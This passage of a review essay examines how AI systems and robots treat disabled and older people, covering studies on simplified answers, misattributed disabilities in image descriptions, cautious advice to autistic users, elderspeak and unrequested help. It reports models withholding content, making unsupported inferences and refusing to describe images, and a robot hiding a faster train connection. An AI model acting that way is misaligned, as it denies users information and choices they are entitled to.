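Upadhyay and colleagues' main recommendation, which doesn't depend on their score, is that models adapt the *format* of an answer to a disability without reducing its *content*. As a rough test, a reader should be able to reconstruct the original answer from the new version without outside knowledge. A blind user might need equations in markup that a screen reader can speak, or a chart turned into a list of values, and both changes pass. The answer about options given to the JAWS user fails, because nobody could recover the derivation from a comparison with insurance.

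The score doesn't fully separate the two. If a model spelled out "the partial derivative of V with respect to t" for a screen reader, the notation loss would rise even though the content was intact. The column without notation is therefore a better guide to content, though it has the same baseline problem.

Simpler vocabulary also changes only the format of an answer if the points stay the same. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a study of automated feedback on student writing, found that when the prompt said a student had a learning disability, the feedback used simpler words but also concentrated on correcting individual words and sentences. The student therefore got less substantive instruction in writing.

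Some people, including some with intellectual disabilities, want simpler content, and Upadhyay and colleagues accept simplification when the user asks for it. They object to making it the default, as some human caregivers do when they simplify their speech to old people. The user then has to ask again for the full answer, hide the disability next time, or accept the simpler one. The researchers call this an "inclusion tax". They suggest instructing models to adapt the presentation but keep the technical depth unless the user explicitly asks for less. They haven't tested whether this works.

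### When the question changes too

An answer's content should stay the same when the user's disability is irrelevant to the question, as it is to a question about option pricing. But someone who asks what to know before going on a cruise with a mobility impairment needs different information, and a model can fail that traveler by leaving it out or getting it wrong.

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested how the answers of 21 language models change when a question mentions a disability. They wrote 234 neutral questions in six areas, including finance, healthcare and technology, and made nine more versions of each by inserting a category of disability. For example, one version of "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" added "as a person with Speech Impairments". Automated tools rated the tone of the answers and how favorably they portrayed people, and another language model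 graded their quality out of ten.

By the paper's formula, its percentages are the share of question pairs in which the disability version scored at least 5% worse than the neutral one. GPT-4o's quality figure of 48.78 means this happened in about 49% of pairs. But the paper often presents such figures as the size of a drop, as when it describes answers about hearing impairments as "over 67% more negative in sentiment".

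Actual grades in the paper show that the drops were much smaller. The figure for quality on speech impairments is 48%. If that were the size of the drop, even a perfect ten would fall to 5.2, but the two models with published grades averaged between 6.8 and 8.0 on those questions. For one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, Panda and colleagues also counted drops of different sizes. Quality fell by at least 5% in 58% of cases, by at least 10% in 30%, and by at least 20% in 12%. (The 58% is itself in doubt, because the main results give 45% for the same model.)

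If the two sets of answers differed only by chance, the disability version would still score lower in nearly half the pairs. Many of the figures for tone are only slightly above 50%, and the paper doesn't report how often the disability version scored better. The result for quality is stronger because the researchers also compared average grades, which count gains as well as losses. The disability versions had lower averages in all 21 models.

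Even that doesn't show that the models treated disabled users worse, because the two versions ask for different things. General advice on saving is easier to give than advice for someone with a speech impairment, and a human adviser might do worse on the second question too. Some questions, such as one about how parents can support children with vision impairments, don't come from a disabled person.

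In some answers, Llama-3.1-8B adapted the content to the wrong disability. It suggested Braille and screen readers for people with hearing impairments, and wheelchair accommodations for people with visual impairments. Panda and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a list of assistive technologies for each impairment to the prompt. They graded two models in six areas. Answers about speech improved in nine of the twelve combinations of model and area, but answers about vision improved in only one.

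### Descriptions of people in photographs

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) tested whether 15 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, describe a person differently when told the person may have a disability. Each model described the people in 200 realistic synthetic images of work and everyday life. It then described them again "considering they may have" a disability, once for each of nine categories, which gave 1,800 pairs of descriptions per model. A language model compared the descriptions in each pair, without seeing the image, and flagged claims about the person that went beyond the first description.

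Some of these claims were absurd. In one of the paper's examples, a model described a man smiling and holding a cup in a still photograph as having a speech impediment, "as evidenced by his slurred speech". Another example suggested that a woman sweeping a floor might have obsessive-compulsive disorder. Open stereotypes, such as calling someone brave for doing ordinary work, were much rarer, appearing in about 10% of pairs or less for every model.

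The rate of unsupported interpretation ranged from 2.72% for GPT-4o to 94.28% for Gemma-3-4B. GPT-4o also abstained in 41.67% of cases, meaning it declined to give all or part of a description, which makes its low rate less impressive. If none of those cases contained an unsupported claim, its rate in the remaining cases was about 5%. Refusals are also of little use to a blind person who relies on such software to describe a photograph.

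Panda and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt, asking for a factual, neutral description without assumptions, stereotypes or judgments of character. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Unsupported interpretation, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.72% → 0% | 41.67% → 40.94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.06% → 0% | 22.28% → 40.89% |
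| Phi-4 | 12.72% → 4.33% | 7.89% → 0.06% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.06% → 4.00% | 0.17% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.28% → 31.94% | 0.22% → 0% |

The sentence reduced unsupported claims in every model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 made few of them without refusing. GPT-4o-mini seems to have improved partly by refusing more often. But its row may contain a copying error, because two of its other results after the change match GPT-4o's to two decimal places.

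The researchers also retrained two small models with *direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the other. They used 1,045 photographs of one person each. Whenever the judging model flagged the description that mentioned a disability, they marked the neutral one as preferred. The retraining reduced unsupported interpretation more than prompting did and eliminated the stereotypes. But a model trained only on such pairs might also learn to ignore disability when it matters, such as when a blind user wants a different kind of description.

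The prompt in this audit tells the model to consider a disability, so some of the speculation comes from the model clumsily following instructions. The images were not meant to show a disability, and Panda and colleagues leave tests with visible signs, such as assistive equipment, to future work. In their closest test of whether models guess disability from appearance, they told five models to imagine that the person had a disability and pick one from a list. The models often picked low vision or impaired mobility, but they had to choose something, so this doesn't show that they would have suspected a disability on their own.

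### Advice to autistic people and older smokers

Disclosing a disability can also change which of two options a model recommends. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), Wohn, Çarık and colleagues collected 345,000 answers from six models to everyday dilemmas, such as whether a tired employee should join colleagues for drinks or go home. They compared how often the models recommended each option with and without a statement that the user is autistic. This design avoids the main weakness of the content-loss score, because random variation could shift the advice in either direction.

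When a user disclosed autism, most of the models gave more cautious advice, more often telling the user to skip social events, avoid confrontation, stick with the familiar and not pursue a romance. One model recommended declining an invitation 74.4% of the time after the disclosure and 15.5% without it. The study can't show whether this shift is a mistake. Someone who mentions autism may want different advice, and the 11 autistic people Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the cautious answers were supportive or infantilizing.

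Two recent tests did something similar with old age. Both stated the age in words and showed the model no old person's face.

*Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reports how 17 models rated the pleasantness of 900 images from the perspective of a young, middle-aged or older adult. Sixteen of the 17 gave lower average ratings as an older adult than as a young one. The clearest mismatch with ratings by real people of different ages was on 54 images that had a sensitive-content warning but that people generally found pleasant. Playing an older adult lowered the models' ratings of these images by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale, whereas older participants rated them 0.44 points higher than younger ones did. Only 41 of the 822 participants were 60 or over, so the human figure is imprecise, but its interval (0.10 to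 0.86) lies entirely above zero. The models' descriptions also mentioned memory and vulnerability more often when they were playing an older adult. Because the models were told which age group to represent, their error was in what they inferred from age, not in identifying it.

The second test found little sign that old people get less information. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) put four questions about quitting smoking to six models on behalf of invented users aged 16, 21, 40 and 68, and repeated each request five times. No model mentioned prescription drugs much less often to the 68-year-olds than to the 40-year-olds; the largest drop was five percentage points. Claude Sonnet (45% of answers) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (72%) referred the 68-year-olds to a doctor or another authority more often than any other age group. That may be sensible advice for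 someone who has smoked for decades, and the users differed in smoking history as well as age.

The 16-year-olds got less information. GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs in 22% of its answers to them and 88% of its answers to the two oldest groups. US guidelines don't recommend these drugs for minors, but a model could still name them and explain why they aren't recommended. Five of the six models also gave fewer facts to users who described themselves as experts than to novices, so models may leave things out even for people they treat as especially competent.

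Yousefi and colleagues tested a remedy that resembles the rule about format and content. Their prompt sets a "factual floor", a list of core facts that every user should get when relevant, and lets tone and vocabulary vary. With this prompt, the gap between age groups in how often answers named prescription drugs shrank to ten percentage points or less in every model. The researchers concede that the floor should depend on age where medical guidance does. The prompt can also reduce the total number of facts given, as it did for Grok 4.3, which had given the most without it. Grok's answers became half as long and more equal across ages, but the share mentioning the health risks of smoking fell from 83% to 63%.

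## How people react to help they did not ask for

A chatbot user who gets a simplified answer may never find out that a fuller one was possible. The woman with the cane notices immediately when the robot takes her elbow, and she has to go along with it or object while other passengers look on. Psychologists have found that people like a blind woman less when she objects to this kind of help.

### What it costs to object

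In *Disability Stereotypes and Biases*, Wang describes two experiments she and her colleagues published in 2015. Both use a story about Mary, a fictional 22-year-old blind woman who gets around on her own with a white cane. She stops at a street corner and asks a pedestrian for directions. In the patronizing version, the pedestrian grabs her arm and insists on taking her where she is going. In the hostile version, the pedestrian ignores her question and tells her to go home.

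In the first experiment, 166 sighted people and 102 blind people judged how appropriate the pedestrian's behavior was. *Consequences for disabled people who confront patronizing help* (Stueven, 2021), a report on a talk by Wang, states that the sighted group considered the grabbing relatively appropriate and the hostility highly inappropriate, while the blind group considered both highly inappropriate. Wang recruited the blind participants through mailing lists of blindness organizations, and people on such lists may have thought about patronizing help more than other blind people have. Even so, a railway that tested its robot only on sighted employees could easily conclude that steering passengers by the elbow was fine.

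The second experiment tested how objecting affected how warm Mary seemed. Each of 249 people read one of four versions, in which the pedestrian either grabbed Mary or was hostile, and she either put up with it or replied that she could handle herself and had only wanted simple directions. Objecting hurt her warmth ratings more when the pedestrian had grabbed her than when the pedestrian had been hostile. When she objected, people who had read about the grabbing rated her 1.5 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who had read about the hostility.

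Wang attributes part of that gap to how readers judged the pedestrian. They rated grabbing 1.95 points more appropriate than hostility, and each extra point of appropriateness went with 0.33 points less warmth for Mary. Multiplying the two gives 0.64 points, or 43% of the gap. The calculation assumes that readers' view of the pedestrian shaped their view of Mary, but some may have disliked Mary's tone and excused the pedestrian because of it.

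Wang and her colleagues followed up with *Consequences of Confronting Patronizing Help for People with Disabilities* (2019), in which participants rated a disabled person before and after the person objected to patronizing help. In the first study, 137 participants rated a blind person as ruder and less warm after the objection, whether the story was about a woman or a man. In the second, with 368 participants, a pedestrian grabbed a blind person or a wheelchair user waiting at a street and tried to steer them across. Participants rated both as less warm after they objected, but the drop was larger for blind people. They also thought it more appropriate to treat a blind person this way. According to Stueven, Wang suspects the difference arises because people see blind people as more dependent, though the cause is unknown.

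The pedestrian never grabs a nondisabled person in these stories, so part of the penalty may be dislike of anyone who answers sharply. That can't explain why participants penalized blind people more than wheelchair users for the same answer. Participants were also reading about an imaginary scene, and might treat a real person better or worse than their ratings suggest.

Refusing a robot's help could still make a passenger look bad to onlookers, even though the robot takes no offense. The people who rated Mary lower were third parties, not the pedestrian she had rebuffed, and a station hall is full of onlookers. They might side with a passenger more readily against a machine than against a well-meaning stranger, but we can't tell from these experiments.

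### When unrequested help is welcome

The experiments measured the downsides of objecting to help. Interviews give a better idea of the downsides of accepting it, which the experiments did not measure. The interviews also show that disabled people often want *unrequested help*, meaning help that someone offers or gives before they ask.

In *Encounters of help*, Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova (2025) interviewed three men with visible disabilities and three women whose disabilities mostly don't show. The participants generally preferred being offered help to having to ask for it. One man, a wheelchair user, said he wants the offered help about 70% of the time and would like more strangers to approach him. He needs help daily, and asking that often can make him feel like an inconvenience.

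If his estimate is right, approaching him is easy to justify. Under the rule applied earlier to frail-looking travelers, if there is a 70% chance that he wants help, approaching him does more good than harm unless an unwanted approach is more than 2.3 times as bad as leaving him without help.

Braithwaite and Eckstein reached a different conclusion in their 2003 study of how disabled people balance their need for assistance against help they don't want. They suggested that disabled people prefer to ask for help, or to accept an offer when they clearly need it. Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova think their result may differ because four of their six participants rarely received offers and were therefore more likely to welcome one. Someone who gets constant offers may feel more like the frail-looking commuter whom the robot approached 480 times a year.

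One of the women stays out of a busy coffee shop if she can't see a free table near the counter, because she can't carry her order and doesn't expect anyone to offer help. Another time, a stranger helped her automatically, and she thought it was because she had a walking stick with her.

The same woman has also had help she didn't want. Men on a train tried to take her luggage while they were still offering to help, then put it up high, and she wondered how she would get it down if they got off before she did. A man with severe sight loss said that strangers had grabbed a blind acquaintance and taken them across roads the acquaintance didn't want to cross. In both cases, the helpers could have found out what to do in a few seconds by asking, which would also have been more respectful.

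Braithwaite and Eckstein found further reasons why help can be unwelcome. A helper who doesn't follow directions can endanger the recipient, the help can be childish in tone, and a helper who makes a fuss draws attention to the recipient.

In *Keep your hands to yourself and use your words*, Heaslip asked twelve people with visual impairments about times when sighted people had helped them without being asked, including times when they welcomed it. They described what had helped, what had made things worse and what they wished the helper had done. Their accounts centered on the assumptions helpers make, the importance of consent, and courtesy and respect. Neither set of interviews is large enough to estimate how often people want unrequested help, but both suggest that how the helper goes about it matters a great deal.

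Declining help takes some care too. The man with sight loss said he declines help in a way that won't put people off, so that they will still offer it to the next blind person. He is probably right to worry about their reaction, given how Wang's participants judged Mary.

### Elderspeak

The unrequested help that the man of eighty received was partly in how people spoke to him. *Elderspeak* is the slow, sing-song, simplified speech that people use with older people, and it sounds like baby talk. According to *The two faces of elderspeak*, speakers raise their pitch, exaggerate their intonation, pause for longer and shorten their sentences. They also add endearments such as "sweetie" and say "we" when they mean "you", as in "we're going to put our sweater on now, aren't we?" In health care, almost one in four utterances addressed to older people contains some elderspeak.

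*Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw, Gordon and Williams, 2020) reviewed 83 articles and identified ageism as the main cause of elderspeak. Signs of old age or impairment prompt younger caregivers to simplify their speech, just as the robot adjusts its behavior in response to a cue.

Researchers have linked elderspeak to *resistance to care* among people with dementia, who may refuse to cooperate, become distressed or physically resist. Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, observed 88 encounters between 53 nursing staff and 16 patients in an American hospital. Elderspeak made up 28.7% of the time staff spent speaking to patients, and patients rejected care in 48.9% of the encounters. Only three encounters contained no elderspeak, so a useful analysis has to compare larger and smaller amounts of it rather than encounters with and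 without it.

*Attention to Elderspeak*, a 2026 article for nurses, reports from observational studies that elderspeak can double the odds of resistance. At double the odds, a resident who would otherwise resist a dressing change 30% of the time would resist 46% of the time, which is less than twice as often but still a large increase.

Observation alone cannot support the article's claim that elderspeak is a major trigger of resistance. A nurse may start saying "sweetheart" to calm a patient who is already pushing her away. Patients with more severe dementia may also hear more elderspeak and resist more often, regardless of how people speak to them.

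Training staff to avoid elderspeak is a better test of cause and effect because researchers can decide who gets the training and when. One trial trained staff caring for nursing home residents who resisted care. *Mealtime Interactions between Nursing Home Staff and Residents with Dementia* analyzes how staff and residents in that trial talked during meals, and reports no association between how they talked and the training. One possible reason is that the training dealt with care activities in general rather than meals specifically. The result suggests that new habits of speech may not carry over from one activity to another. Since the analysis concerns language, it doesn't show whether residents resisted trained staff less.

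Elderspeak would be easier to defend if it helped people understand, but the research that Shaw, Gordon and Williams reviewed is divided on whether it does, partly because researchers define elderspeak differently and test different versions of it. The coding scheme in *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful* (Shaw, Ward and Weimar, 2023) lists eleven features, including exaggerated praise and laughter, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect. Longer pauses and simpler sentences could plausibly help some listeners, though the evidence is too mixed to rely on. Calling the man "sweetie" gives him no information about his train, and saying "we" might leave him unsure who is supposed to change platforms. The robot could therefore slow down for a passenger who asks it to without adopting the other features of elderspeak.

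Many of Wang's sighted participants sided with the helper, but onlookers don't always do so. *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients* cites earlier findings that observers rate nurses who use elderspeak as less respectful, competent and caring.

### Unrequested help from AI

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether people also dislike unrequested help when it comes from software rather than a person. They measured *self-threat*, the feeling that something challenges one's sense of being good or successful, using statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

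In the first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for ideas, and others that a message offering help had popped up while they were working. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. In the second experiment, 571 workers read about an AI assistant built into PowerPoint. It either helped when they asked, offered to help and waited for an answer, or said it had taken "the liberty" of drafting the presentation. The table gives average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more threat or more willingness.

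| Helper | How the help came about | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague | Unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | Requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | Unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PowerPoint assistant | Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PowerPoint assistant | Offered | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PowerPoint assistant | Provided without asking | 2.84 | 5.08 |

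Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help in every comparison, but the increase was much smaller for ChatGPT (about a quarter of a standard deviation) than for Taylor, the colleague (about four-fifths). Most of that difference arose because people found requested help more threatening from ChatGPT than from Taylor. Harari and Amir suggest that asking a colleague for help is a normal part of working together because colleagues exchange favors, whereas nobody can return a favor to ChatGPT.

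In the second experiment, offering help was no less threatening than simply providing it. Offering scored 0.09 points higher on self-threat, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval, calculated from the published test result, runs from roughly 0.2 points less threat for offering to 0.4 points more. Asking first might therefore reduce self-threat a little, but a large reduction is unlikely in this setting.

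The result may not apply to the woman with the cane. The assistant that offered help told workers to upload their data, while the other had already produced a draft, so the messages also differed in how much work they left to the user. More importantly, a worker can delete an unwanted draft, but the woman can't undo being steered across a hall, and her objection doesn't depend on whether she doubts her own competence. The participants were working adults with an average age of about 40, and Harari and Amir didn't select them for disability or old age. These participants also reported only what they expected to feel and do, with no actual assistant to accept or refuse.

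People who worked with a physical robot reacted more favorably to unrequested help. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) showed 18 adults a color pattern for 30 seconds, then had them build it from memory as a seven-layer tower of toy bricks. Each layer needed four bricks, one of which was across the table, too far away to reach without standing up. Everyone did the task under three conditions, which were alone, with a small wheeled robot that helped on request, and with the same robot acting on its own initiative. In the third condition, the robot fetched the distant brick as soon as the participant had placed the first brick of a layer, and it flashed red and said "Error" when a color was wrong.

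Twelve of the 18 participants (67%) preferred the robot that took the initiative, five preferred the one that waited for a request, and one preferred to work alone. Yet they finished faster alone than with either kind of help, and their average rating for feeling in control was about the same in all three versions. With so few people, the 95% interval for the preference runs from 41% to 87%, so the result is compatible with a slight majority preferring something other than the proactive robot.

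The robot's help may also have been better timed than an autonomous one's would be, because a person was secretly controlling it from a desk three meters away. The result differs from that of a 2017 experiment by Baraglia and others. Arreghini and colleagues report that people in that experiment worked best with a proactive robot, but most still wanted to decide when it stepped in.

Waiting for people to ask can also leave them without help they need. San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, gave 20 people a 32-piece assembly task with a robot arm and hid one piece in a cardboard box. Participants could call a human assistant in another room by saying "NEED HELP". They took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask after realizing they needed help, and two never asked. Afterward, 13 mentioned a fear of bothering the assistant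 and seven a fear that the assistant would judge them.

In San Martin and colleagues' study, 11 participants liked the idea of a robot that helps unasked, and 11 liked the idea of asking it for help. These counts don't quite support the paper's conclusion that people prefer proactive help from a robot. The participants also had to imagine the robot's help, since only a human had assisted them. Their preferences about human helpers are more informative, because 14 of the 20 would rather ask a person for help than have a person step in.

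### Why the results differ

These findings may conflict less than they appear to. Harari and Amir measured a small average increase in an unpleasant feeling, while Arreghini and colleagues asked people to pick a favorite. Someone can find an offer slightly belittling and still prefer to have it.

The kind of task probably matters too. In the tower experiment, the fourth brick was out of reach for everybody, and the robot brought it to everybody, so fetching it implied nothing about the person at the table. Offering a consultant ideas can suggest that she has none of her own. Harari and Amir chose the presentation because other people would judge it and because workers tend to see such tasks as part of who they are. If this explanation is right, passengers should find it less insulting when a robot offers directions to everyone in front of a broken elevator than when it offers them only to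 people with canes.

Timing also differed. The robot delivered a brick just before the participant needed it, whereas ChatGPT's message arrived while the worker was working with no sign of trouble. Nine of the people San Martin and colleagues interviewed worried about help that comes too soon, and one thought an experienced worker wouldn't want the robot to step in very quickly. Yet most participants were stuck for about a minute at some point. A robot will leave some people struggling if it always waits for a request and annoy experts if it never does.

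A person's history with other helpers may change what an offer means to them. A volunteer who accepts a toy brick probably hasn't spent years dealing with strangers who assume he can't manage. The woman with the cane may have, and the same gesture could remind her of those strangers. None of the three research teams recruited people because they were disabled or old, so we can't infer her reaction from the 67% who liked the proactive robot. We also can't assume she would dislike being offered help, since several of the disabled people Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova interviewed wished for more offers.

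The findings are hardest to reconcile on whether people are more comfortable with a machine or a person. San Martin's participants expected to feel less judged by a robot than by a person, but Harari and Amir's participants found requested help more threatening from ChatGPT than from a colleague. The helpers weren't really comparable, since San Martin's was an unfamiliar assistant in another room and Harari and Amir's was a teammate. The kind of help also differed, and people may be relieved when a machine locates a missing piece but not when it supplies the ideas for their own presentation.

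Bystanders, as well as the helper, affect how people react to help. The wheelchair user who wanted more offers said that accepting help makes it less obvious that he is struggling, and that when he has to ask, he likes to do it privately. A robot that called out an offer to him across the station hall would take away that privacy.

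## The disability-ethics critique of protective technology and the reply from care ethics

In the interviews about unrequested help, one man said strangers had taken a blind acquaintance across roads the acquaintance didn't want to cross. Another interviewee, a woman, stays out of a busy coffee shop because she expects that nobody will offer to carry her order. Disability scholars base their critique of protective technology on experiences like the blind man's. Philosophers of care, starting from experiences like the woman's, reply that failing to notice what someone needs is also a wrong. The two groups agree on more than their different terms suggest, but they disagree about who should decide what a person needs.

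### Paternalism that rests on disability

*The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) defines *ableist paternalism* as well-meant paternalism based on the mistaken assumption that disabled people need someone to help, save or tutor them just because they are disabled. It can take the form of unwanted help, of treating adults like children, or of dismissing people's decisions on the grounds that they don't really know what they want. People are at risk of it because others perceive them as disabled, whatever their impairment. A robot that reacts to white canes and wheelchairs therefore automates the perception that puts them at risk.

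The charge applies only to help given "just because" a person is disabled. If the station robot blocks the woman with the cane from walking into an open maintenance shaft, and would do the same for a sighted commuter looking at his phone, it is reacting to the shaft, not to her disability. When it takes her elbow on a clear path to the elevator, her disability is the only reason.

Robots don't have the intentions that lie behind human paternalism, so Ghosh and colleagues use the term *robot-mediated paternalism*. It occurs when a robot is involved in an action meant to benefit a user who doesn't know its aim or doesn't want it. The word "mediated" directs attention to the people who designed the robot. The problem can lie in the robot's overall aim, such as getting someone to eat healthily, or in how it pursues that aim. The robot could suggest recipes, which is mild, or report the user's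 lapses, which is less so. It could also physically remove the unhealthy food.

This definition is broader than Dworkin's in one respect, because it doesn't require interference with the person's liberty or autonomy. If the robot shows the man of eighty a timetable in large type and he doesn't know why, that seems to count as paternalism, as would quietly slowing down near people with walkers. Calling either of these paternalistic weakens the word, so Dworkin's requirement of interference is worth keeping. But the broader definition draws attention to aims that users never learn about, which are easy to build into software.

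### María and her son

The main example in the paper is María, an older woman who lives alone and has recently had a stroke. She now has trouble with memory, vision and balance, among other things. Her son Matthew lives several hours away and worries about a second stroke. María refuses to move to assisted living or let a nurse visit, so he offers her a social robot that would monitor her health and alert him. She dislikes the idea and says she can take care of herself.

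Ghosh and colleagues point out that María needs to consent to both the robot and its alerts. If Matthew imposes the robot on her, its mere presence is paternalistic. If she accepts it, each alert it sends without her consent is still paternalistic. They want mother and son to decide together, and they ask, but don't answer, what should happen if the two can't agree. One of them must then prevail, and María seems to have the stronger claim because the home and the medical information are hers.

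Whether the plan is also ableist depends on Matthew's reasons. María could instead have had a heart condition that made a sudden emergency just as likely but left her memory, sight and balance intact. If Matthew would still have pressed the same robot on her, he is responding to the danger. If he would have accepted her refusal, it looks as though she has lost the right to say no because of her impairments. The comparison is imperfect, because poor memory or balance could make it harder for her to call for help, and severe memory loss could affect her ability to make this decision at all.

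Ghosh and colleagues propose looking for the sources of such conflicts at three levels. The first is structural, since clinicians, funders, designers and disabled users have unequal power and different interests. The second is the design process, from the first idea until the robot leaves the home, during which these people decide what counts as a benefit to the user. The third is the interaction itself, such as an alert that María didn't want.

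An engineer who considered only the interaction might give María a button to cancel an alert before it goes out. The button would help her, but the product would still exist to report on parents to their children, a purpose somebody chose without her. UC San Diego's *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting It Wrong* lists questions that could help designers notice this problem earlier. One question, written for research on technology for autistic people, is whether the design gives more weight to the views of non-autistic third parties than to those of autistic users. The same question, asked about older users, applies well to Matthew's robot.

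Ghosh and colleagues present the three levels as a plan for analysis and don't measure how often robots behave this way. They intended to turn the levels into a checklist of questions for designers rather than general rules, because decisions about health depend so much on context.

### Technology as a fix

An idea for a product can be paternalistic before anyone builds it. The philosopher Ashley Shew introduced the term *technoableism* for cases in which designers assume that disability is a problem for technology to fix. An advertisement might celebrate a powered exoskeleton because it lets a paralyzed man stand and take a few slow steps. But if he gets around faster and more comfortably in his wheelchair, the exoskeleton mainly caters to other people's belief that walking is better.

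The objection is to the assumption, so someone can make it and still use a great deal of technology. On Disability Rights Florida's podcast *You First*, Shew and Mallory Kay Nelson discuss the need for disabled people to lead the development of such technology. The man might want the exoskeleton for reasons of his own, perhaps to look his friends in the eye at a wedding, and it would be odd to tell him on behalf of disabled people that he shouldn't.

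Liz Jackson coined a more mocking term, the *disability dongle*, in 2019. A dongle is a small adapter that makes one device compatible with another. In CASTAC's *Disability Dongle* (2022), Jackson explains that the name was a joke about designs "for" disabled people that win attention and awards even though disabled people have raised valid concerns about them. She was reacting to what she calls a cycle of "extraction and abandonment", in which disabled people test prototypes that never reach the market.

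Ghosh and colleagues give the example of the stair-climbing wheelchair, which they consider impressive but impractical, and which leaves the stairs in place. This is a convincing criticism of public policy, because a ramp serves every wheelchair user who comes to the building, as well as people with strollers and suitcases. It is less convincing as a judgment about every buyer. A woman whose friends all live in old walk-up apartments can't install a ramp in each of them, and she may reasonably want the chair now.

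The station robot could become a dongle too. If the railway buys it to lead blind passengers to their trains and then decides it doesn't need to install spoken announcements, passengers who could have found the platform alone will have to accept an escort.

### Who gets to decide

Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, argue that designers of assistive technology should ask "Do they get to decide?" about disabled people, instead of the field's usual question, "Can they do it?", which means whether a disabled person can complete a task without help. They reached this view by analyzing 90 papers, published from 2011 to 2025, about technology and disabled people's social lives. Many of these papers used "autonomy" to mean doing things alone, when it should mean acting on one's own values and interests.

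One study they discuss concerned smartwatches meant to make children more autonomous. The system reduced parents' involvement even when children preferred to work on their goals with their parents. It was designed on the assumption that children move only from shared control to self-control, so it treated a child who wanted to keep sharing control as if her development were incomplete. The study also found a form of reliance that families liked. They could keep the peace by blaming the device for unpopular decisions, such as limits on screen time.

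Separating control from independence produces four situations instead of two. Jang and colleagues arrange them in a matrix by whether someone acts alone or with others and whether that person sets the terms. The table applies this matrix to the woman with the cane.

| | Others set the terms | She sets the terms, and others respect them |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | The railway removes its staff and leaves her to cope with a silent departure board | She walks to platform 6 while the robot keeps out of her way |
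| With help | The robot takes her elbow and steers her to the elevator | She asks a guide to walk beside her and tells him which way to go |

Jang and colleagues want designers to move people from the left column to the right, in whichever row those people prefer. Their goal is not independence, since both situations in the top row would then be successes. They call everything in the left column *dependence*, so a person can be dependent while alone. This is not how the word is ordinarily used, but it explains why the woman might feel equally powerless in front of the silent board and in the robot's grip.

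Jang and colleagues use *relational sovereignty* to mean the power to choose between acting alone and acting with others, and to set the terms. They acknowledge that the word "sovereignty" comes from Indigenous political movements, and they prefer it to "autonomy" because a choice is worth little if other people can ignore it. In an online meeting, autonomy might give a man who stutters a chance to speak, but sovereignty would require the group and the software to let him finish. People who stutter have helped design features that do this, including an "I'm not done" signal and a pause before fluent speakers can jump back in.

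Jang and colleagues also want people to define success for themselves. The station robot hid the four-minute connection from the eighty-year-old man because it assumed that an easy change mattered more to him than an early arrival. Another passenger his age might prefer to spend half an hour over a coffee, and in Jang and colleagues' view neither preference is a mistake for a robot to correct.

Asking who decides is not enough to guide a designer when two people's decisions conflict. The enforced pause gives the man who stutters more control by taking some away from everyone else in the meeting. That is probably fair, but showing that it is requires a theory of fairness, since the other speakers would also like to set the terms. The evidence is also narrow. The 90 papers are in English and come from leading computing conferences and journals, and Jang and colleagues selected them partly for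 their theoretical richness. They note that most of the work comes from institutions in the Global North, and that autonomy and authority mean different things in other cultures.

### The case for noticing need

Making decisions takes effort that some people can't manage. Andriella and colleagues note that settings users must configure themselves disadvantage people who lack technical expertise, time or confidence. A robot built for an "average" user doesn't need configuring, but it may fail the particular person using it. A designer who tried to avoid every presumption about users could end up with a machine that works best for people who were already doing well.

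The point is strongest for people with dementia. *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021) argues for robots that adapt with little or no input from users, because people with dementia and those who care for them often have no time or resources to learn a new system. Late in the disease, spoken prompts no longer work. Kubota's group built Spoonbot, a tabletop robot that encourages people at this stage to eat by playing their favorite music and giving them movements to imitate. A Spoonbot that required spoken consent before each meal would be useless to these people.

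Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that grew out of feminist work in the 1980s, treats dependence as an ordinary part of human life. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Eva Feder Kittay, writing partly as the mother of a daughter with severe cognitive disabilities, objects to political theories that picture society as an agreement among independent adults. Everyone begins life dependent, most people become dependent again through illness or age, and some are dependent throughout. On this view, needing help is no disgrace, and a society that makes no provision for it leaves out some of its members and the people who look after them.

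Joan Tronto's *Moral Boundaries* (1993) divides care into four phases and attaches a virtue to each. Someone has to notice a need (attentiveness), accept that something must be done about it (responsibility), do it well (competence), and find out how the person receives it (responsiveness). Tronto considers failing to notice a need to be itself a moral failing. People with power can often get by without seeing what others need, and their ignorance is no excuse when they have arranged their lives so that they never find out.

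A railway might order a robot that treats every passenger identically, so that nobody can accuse the railway of prejudice. The robot speaks at one speed, ends a conversation after ten seconds of silence and never approaches anyone. A man who types his questions into speech software takes longer than ten seconds, so the robot rolls away before he has finished. The design relies on no insulting assumption about him, but treating him the same as everyone else has still excluded him.

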